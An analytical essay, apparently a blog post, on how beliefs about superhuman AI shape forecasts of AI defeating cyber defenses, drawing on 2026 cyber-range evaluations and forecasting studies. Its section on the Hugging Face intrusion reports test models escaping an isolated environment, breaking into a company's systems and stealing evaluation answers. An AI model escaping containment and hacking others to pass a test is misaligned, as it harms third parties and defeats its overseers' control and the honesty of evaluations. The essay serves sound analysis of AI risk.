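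An incident earlier in 2026 divided observers in a similar way. Hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, people in AI safety mostly saw an alignment failure that would become more dangerous as agents became more capable. Security professionals mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions, and didn't think AI hacking had reached a new milestone. Both groups were alarmed, but only the first group's alarm depended much on how capable AI would become.

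### The four combinations

The table places each writer by what they had published as of the date given. The first row includes people who accept superhuman AI only for the sake of argument. The second row includes people who leave superhuman AI out of their argument without denying that it will come.

| | Expects attackers to prevail | Expects defense to hold or recover |
|---|---|---|
| Expects or grants broadly superhuman AI | Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025; Kokotajlo, July 2025 | Buterin, July 2025 (long run) |
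| Doubts it, or argues without it | Schneier, in Schneier on Security, October 2025 (short run); Hanson, in Overcoming Bias, May 2026 (short run); Krugman, October 2026 (short run); Murphy and Stone, August 2025 (weak organizations, near future); Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, 2022 | Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025 (less sure by September 2026); Schneier, in Schneier on Security, May 2026 (long run); Hanson and Krugman, same sources (long run) |

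Every cell in the table has someone in it, so some people do hold each belief without the other. The table can't show how common each combination is, because it covers a handful of prominent writers. Surveying the same people on both questions could show that.

Buterin is alone in his cell, and his optimism depends on defenders having superhuman AI too.

The lower left cell has the most people in it, but most of them believe something weaker than H, the claim that the leading AI could break into any system it needed to. Schneier, Hanson and Krugman predict several bad years for software as it exists now. Murphy and Stone write about organizations that defend themselves poorly, and they expect leading technology companies to invest in new defenses. Karnofsky comes closest to H, because he thinks a large enough population of human-level AIs might infiltrate computers worldwide and gain control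 of most other people's equipment. Among these writers, the weaker claim, about existing systems, is often independent of any belief in superhuman AI, while H appears mainly among people who expect superhuman AI. We would expect this pattern if H were mostly derived from a belief in superhuman AI and the weaker claim were not.

Whether Hanson's argument helps someone combine the two kinds of pessimism depends on when they expect superhuman AI. Suppose his bad years last from 2027 to 2031. A pessimist who expects superhuman AI in 2029 can use his argument, because most software would still be weak. By 2040, developers would have had nine more years to finish replacing the weak software, so a pessimist who expects superhuman AI then would need a separate argument that the new software could also be broken, or that many organizations would never install it.

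### What would be left without superhuman AI

Schneier, Hanson, Krugman, and Murphy and Stone did not use superhuman AI as a premise in arguing that AI will defeat cyber defenses, so their arguments would be unaffected if they became convinced that AI would never be broadly superhuman.

If Yudkowsky and Soares stopped believing in superhuman AI, they would lose their main reason for expecting AI to defeat cyber defenses, which is that it would be better than people at almost everything. The same is true of Demski, who argues that a superintelligence would find a better method than any that people could name. Any of them might still be alarmed about hacking for Schneier's reasons.

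Karnofsky and Kokotajlo each have some arguments that AI will defeat cyber defenses that depend on superintelligence and some that don't. Karnofsky could drop the assumption of superintelligence and still argue from human-level AIs and badly secured servers. Kokotajlo would still think that offense generally has the advantage, but he has said too little about computer networks to show how confident he would remain.

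A second reason for a belief can make it much harder to dislodge. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 60% chance that a superhuman AI will arrive and be able to hack the servers it needs, and a 50% chance that lesser AIs could find enough weak servers anyway. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. Convincing this pessimist that superhuman AI is impossible would reduce the 80% only to 50%, while a pessimist who had only the first reason would have no reason left.

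However, the two reasons are probably not independent, because both are stronger when software is full of flaws. If defenders cleared the backlog and developers replaced the worst old code, lesser AIs would find fewer weak servers. So would a superhuman AI, though it might still get in by deceiving people or by finding flaws that everyone else had missed. Evidence that AI progress was stalling would weaken only the first reason, so a pessimist who holds both could lose more confidence from a decade of successful patching than from learning that superintelligence was impossible.

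## How far present-day cyber evidence should move each side

We don't yet have evidence from a decade of patching, but plenty of other evidence about AI hacking appeared in 2026. In the two-variable model, evidence can change any of three probabilities: P(G), that a broadly superhuman AI will arrive; P(H|G), that such an AI could break into any system it needed to; and P(H|not-G), that a less capable AI could. A result that greatly changes one may hardly affect the other two.

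### Mythos Preview on simulated networks

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results from two kinds of test. One kind was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

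The other tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

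AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, ten attempts each would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

Both ranges started with the attacker already on the network. They had no security staff and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. For these reasons, the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

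Nobody was defending the network, so the results measure the attacker's skill, not the offense-defense balance. If a second copy of Mythos Preview had been defending it, the attacker might have succeeded just as often or not at all.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) argues that ranges without defenders are becoming too easy to be informative, and proposes adding AI defenders that respond during the attack. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) gives a reason to think defenders would matter. The models it tested completed a fair share of realistic attacks, but their results varied widely between runs, and they left warning signs when the target had defenses.

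### Harder targets

Zero Energy, the range that two OpenAI models solved in every completed run, was a better test because AISI had not planted a way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, as Constantin reports, and the NCSC reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

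Zero Energy had automated security controls but, like the earlier ranges, no security team. Thesis9 adds that the range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

In about seven months, the best result went from three successes in ten on a weak network to success in every run on a hardened one. An optimist who had expected standard good practice to keep lesser AI out should considerably raise their P(H|not-G).

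Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. The model solved 63% of the Easy challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenge. An optimist can reasonably take the Elite result as evidence that some real targets can still withstand the AI of late 2026, but the improvement on Hard challenges makes it risky to assume that they will for long.

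### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. The test requires a model to turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The models found a way onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers, and took them by breaking into its systems. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

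Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, five days before OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts through security alerts flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstructed what the attackers had done, and separated real damage from decoys. The agents did in hours what would usually take days.

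The company first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but the requests were blocked by safety filters, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. In this case the attacker had better AI than the defender and could use it without restrictions.

GLM-5.2 helped explain the attack on Hugging Face only after OpenAI's models had taken everything they targeted, and it didn't identify the culprit. Scott Alexander makes these points in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, in response to people who celebrated GLM-5.2 as the model that defended Hugging Face. A different AI system did help Hugging Face notice the intrusion, but not in time to protect the answers.

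The intrusion is better evidence about P(H|not-G) than any of the ranges, because Hugging Face was a working company with people responsible for its security. The models also needed particular information, so they couldn't just attack the weakest machine on the internet. But this is a single case that became famous because the attack succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such attacks fail.

### How people read the intrusion

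Alexander didn't think the intrusion should have surprised anyone familiar with the arguments about AI risk, and he found it hard to understand people who had changed their minds because of it. One of them was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Altman said OpenAI had paused training afterward, and that AI development might need to go slowly enough for society to strengthen its defenses.

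Alexander says the economist Tyler Cowen was somewhat reassured by how little harm the intrusion did. Alexander replied that light rain at the edge of a hurricane is no reason to expect a mild hurricane. The reply works if we already know that the danger grows, as we do with hurricanes. AI's hacking skill is clearly growing, but Cowen could answer that defenses may improve too, which the hurricane comparison leaves out.

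Skeptics of Mythos Preview had made a similar argument in the spring, noting that GPT-5.5 matched the model on many hacking tests and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI answered that some comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. That weakens the claim that the two models were equal, but the lack of a catastrophe is still modest evidence that releasing a strong model publicly doesn't immediately lead to disaster.

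Other skeptics blamed carelessness. Observational Epidemiology's *Carl Brown explains why being an AI developer is the best job* summarizes Brown's view that OpenAI made beginner's mistakes in isolating the test, that Hugging Face did about as badly, and that AI companies turn every failure into marketing. Willison thought the marketing theory implausible because Hugging Face would have had to be part of the deception. But Brown's point about carelessness doesn't depend on deception. If he is right, the intrusion supports the existing-systems claim more than it supports any claim about well-protected systems.

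Two readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether a good enough hacker can break any defense. One argued that any lock yields to a good enough lockpicker, so a company testing a superhuman hacker should disconnect the computer from all networks, or at least have people watching who can shut it down. The other replied that physical locks always have some looseness to exploit, but a program need not contain a way in, so a perfect sandbox is possible, though extremely hard to build. The intrusion can't settle this, because a flaw in one sandbox is consistent with both views.

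Much of the argument about the intrusion concerned alignment rather than hacking ability. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris warned pessimists not to cite it as proof that alignment training fails, because he suspected that some of the models had never had any. Whether or not he is right, the intrusion shows that the models were able to break in.

### Why a pessimist might hardly move

The table gives a rough judgment of what each result contributes to the three probabilities.

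| Evidence | That superhuman AI is coming | That it could break in anywhere | That lesser AI could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on AISI's ranges | Slight support | Almost none | Support, for weakly defended networks |
| The two Astra models on Zero Energy | Some support | Slight support | Strong support, for networks nobody is watching |
| No Elite challenge solved in Irregular's tests | Almost none | Almost none | Some evidence against |
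| The Hugging Face intrusion | Slight support | Some support, because it shows how defenders respond | Strong support, from one company |

The table's weakest entries are in the third column, which covers the probability that a superhuman AI could break in anywhere. That probability matters most to a pessimist who is confident of G. They can argue that all the results concern AI far weaker than the one they fear. Most of the targets also had little protection or nobody watching them, so the tests didn't show how strong defenses would fare. By this argument, almost nothing in the table should change the pessimist's estimate of that probability.

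A pessimist who reasons this way can treat a successful attack today as real evidence about superhuman AI and a successful defense as only weak evidence. If a model breaks into a network, a more capable model could presumably do the same, but if the model fails, a more capable one might still succeed. AISI makes a similar point when it describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

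But this holds only while the target stays the same. Hugging Face closed the entry point the models had used, and Mozilla removed a whole route of attack from Firefox. A superhuman AI in 2035 will attack the systems of 2035, which may be better or worse defended than those in today's tests.

A pessimist who already puts P(H|G) at 0.95 also can't raise it much. An optimist who puts it at 0.5 can, and should ask whether the defenses they were counting on resemble Zero Energy's.

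### Predictions that came true

Alexander and other pessimists can say that they barely reacted to the intrusion because they had expected something like it. That is a sound reason, but it implies that they should have become less pessimistic if nothing like it had happened.

Suppose a pessimist whose P(H) is 0.80 thinks it 90% likely that an AI will break into a real company on its own initiative by the end of 2026. The break-in happens, and P(H) rises to 0.82. Before they knew the outcome, their 0.80 must have been the average of what they would believe in the two cases, weighted by how likely each was. If x is what they would believe after a year with no break-in:

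0.80 = 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × x

This gives x = 0.62, so a year without a break-in should have reduced the pessimist's P(H) by 0.18, nine times as much as the break-in raised it.

An optimist might start with a P(H) of 0.275 and give the break-in only a 30% chance. If a quiet year would lower their P(H) to 0.20, then by the same calculation the break-in should raise it to 0.45. The two people started 0.525 apart and end up 0.37 apart, mostly because the optimist moved. All these numbers are illustrative, but in general people who expected an event should react less when it happens and more when it doesn't.

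Some pessimists may reply that a quiet year wouldn't have changed their minds either, because P(H|G) concerns an AI that doesn't exist yet. That is consistent, but then they can't count the intrusion as confirming their belief about H, and they need other support for it. General capability supports premise 2, that a superhuman AI would be good at hacking. It doesn't show that the target will contain usable flaws or that defenders will fail to remove them in time. Most of the evidence for those two premises comes from present-day software and the people who maintain it, so a pessimist who dismisses present-day evidence loses much of the support for the premises as well as the evidence against them.

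A belief that no current observation could change can be reasonable. Shannon's proof, for example, justifies believing that the one-time pad hides a message without any new experiment, but the pessimists' inference has no such proof.

### What hacking results say about general progress

Even if G screens off cyber evidence from H, the evidence can still change P(G). AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range, and Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts this year and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

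An optimist who relies on slow progress should take this seriously. But it is limited evidence about G, because hacking is easy to practice and grade, and Epoch AI's cyber index is weak evidence that hacking has recently advanced faster than other abilities. The inference would be stronger if AI had improved as quickly at work that is hard to grade.

The evidence can also move P(H|G) by changing when people expect superhuman AI, even if it doesn't change whether they expect it. Suppose owners will need until 2032 to replace their worst software. An optimist who expected superhuman AI in 2036 would have thought the owners had four years to spare. If hacking results and other evidence persuade the optimist that it will arrive in 2030, two years before the owners finish, the optimist should raise P(H|G) despite having learned nothing about how secure the replacement software will be.

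### Whether defenders use AI in time

Evidence about how people respond may stay relevant longer than evidence about what a model can do. A hospital that takes months to approve a new security tool in 2026 may still take months in 2029, while a hacking score from 2026 is weak evidence about what an AI ten times as capable could do. Evidence of such delays bears directly on premise 4, even if the attacker is superhuman.

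The restrictions that hindered Hugging Face also affected other defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders had met frequent refusals from leading models. Within weeks, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for defenders it had vetted. This is good evidence that companies can correct this kind of mistake quickly, though the model helps only defenders who pass the vetting and have staff to use it.

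Dave Chismon of the NCSC said that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He said AI-enabled attacks would therefore probably grow while automated defenses struggled to keep up. By then, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

On November 24, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses were new, and the AI tools gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Some criminals may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so the total number of attacks may have risen by less than the number that used AI.

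In a speech covered by Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC head Richard Horne blamed neglect rather than new methods, warning that AI could now find and exploit vulnerabilities that organizations had tolerated for too long. He also said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Linux developers are using the time they have to fix vulnerabilities, but the organizations that the NCSC is worried about are not, and patches don't protect companies that fail to install them.

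So a pessimist who expects superhuman AI within a few years has good reason to keep P(H|G) high for neglected systems. For the best-maintained software, evidence from the same months favors the optimist, because its developers adopted AI quickly and fixed flaws faster than ever before. Which kind of system matters more depends on whether the AI could use any weak server or would need a well-guarded one.

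### An earlier attempt to find evidence that would move both sides

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find such evidence before any of this happened. An earlier tournament had revealed large disagreements about AI between experts and generalist forecasters. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people from both groups for a follow-up study, published in 2024. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other questions, gave a median of 0.12%.

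The participants debated, read each other's arguments and looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and could change their forecasts. They estimated how much each possible answer would move them. One of the best questions was whether an outside evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, which is close to what pessimists fear a hacking AI would do.

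Neither group moved much toward the other during the study. They expected the answer to one of the top questions to close about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of twenty. This figure is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their probability. A question can therefore score low either because neither answer would change minds much, or because an answer that would change them a lot seems unlikely.

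The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become very powerful. This fits the idea that disagreements about catastrophe are often about G.

The study was small and asked about extinction and similar disasters, not hacking. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version, and its subtitle refers to the limits of this kind of collaboration. The institute has since surveyed a range of experts about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, which bears on P(G). However, there seems to be no published follow-up asking the original participants whether the events of 2026 changed their forecasts.

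### Who changed their minds in 2026

It is hard to find people who say Mythos Preview itself changed their minds. Kapoor and Narayanan changed their minds most clearly during the year, becoming more worried about hacking while keeping their general view of AI. Altman, who had already accepted that AI could be dangerous, came to see the danger as more urgent. Both changes were toward more concern, as the two-variable model predicts when people who doubted lesser AI see it succeed.

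There is no comparable example of a prominent pessimist who became less worried because of Mozilla's fixes or the record number of patches. Kokotajlo did become more hopeful that summer, but because of an open letter in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI development. Astral Codex Ten reports that the letter raised his estimate of humanity's chance of survival by several percentage points. The letter was evidence that people might slow AI down, which affects when superhuman AI arrives and how ready people will be, but not whether cyber defenses can keep it out.
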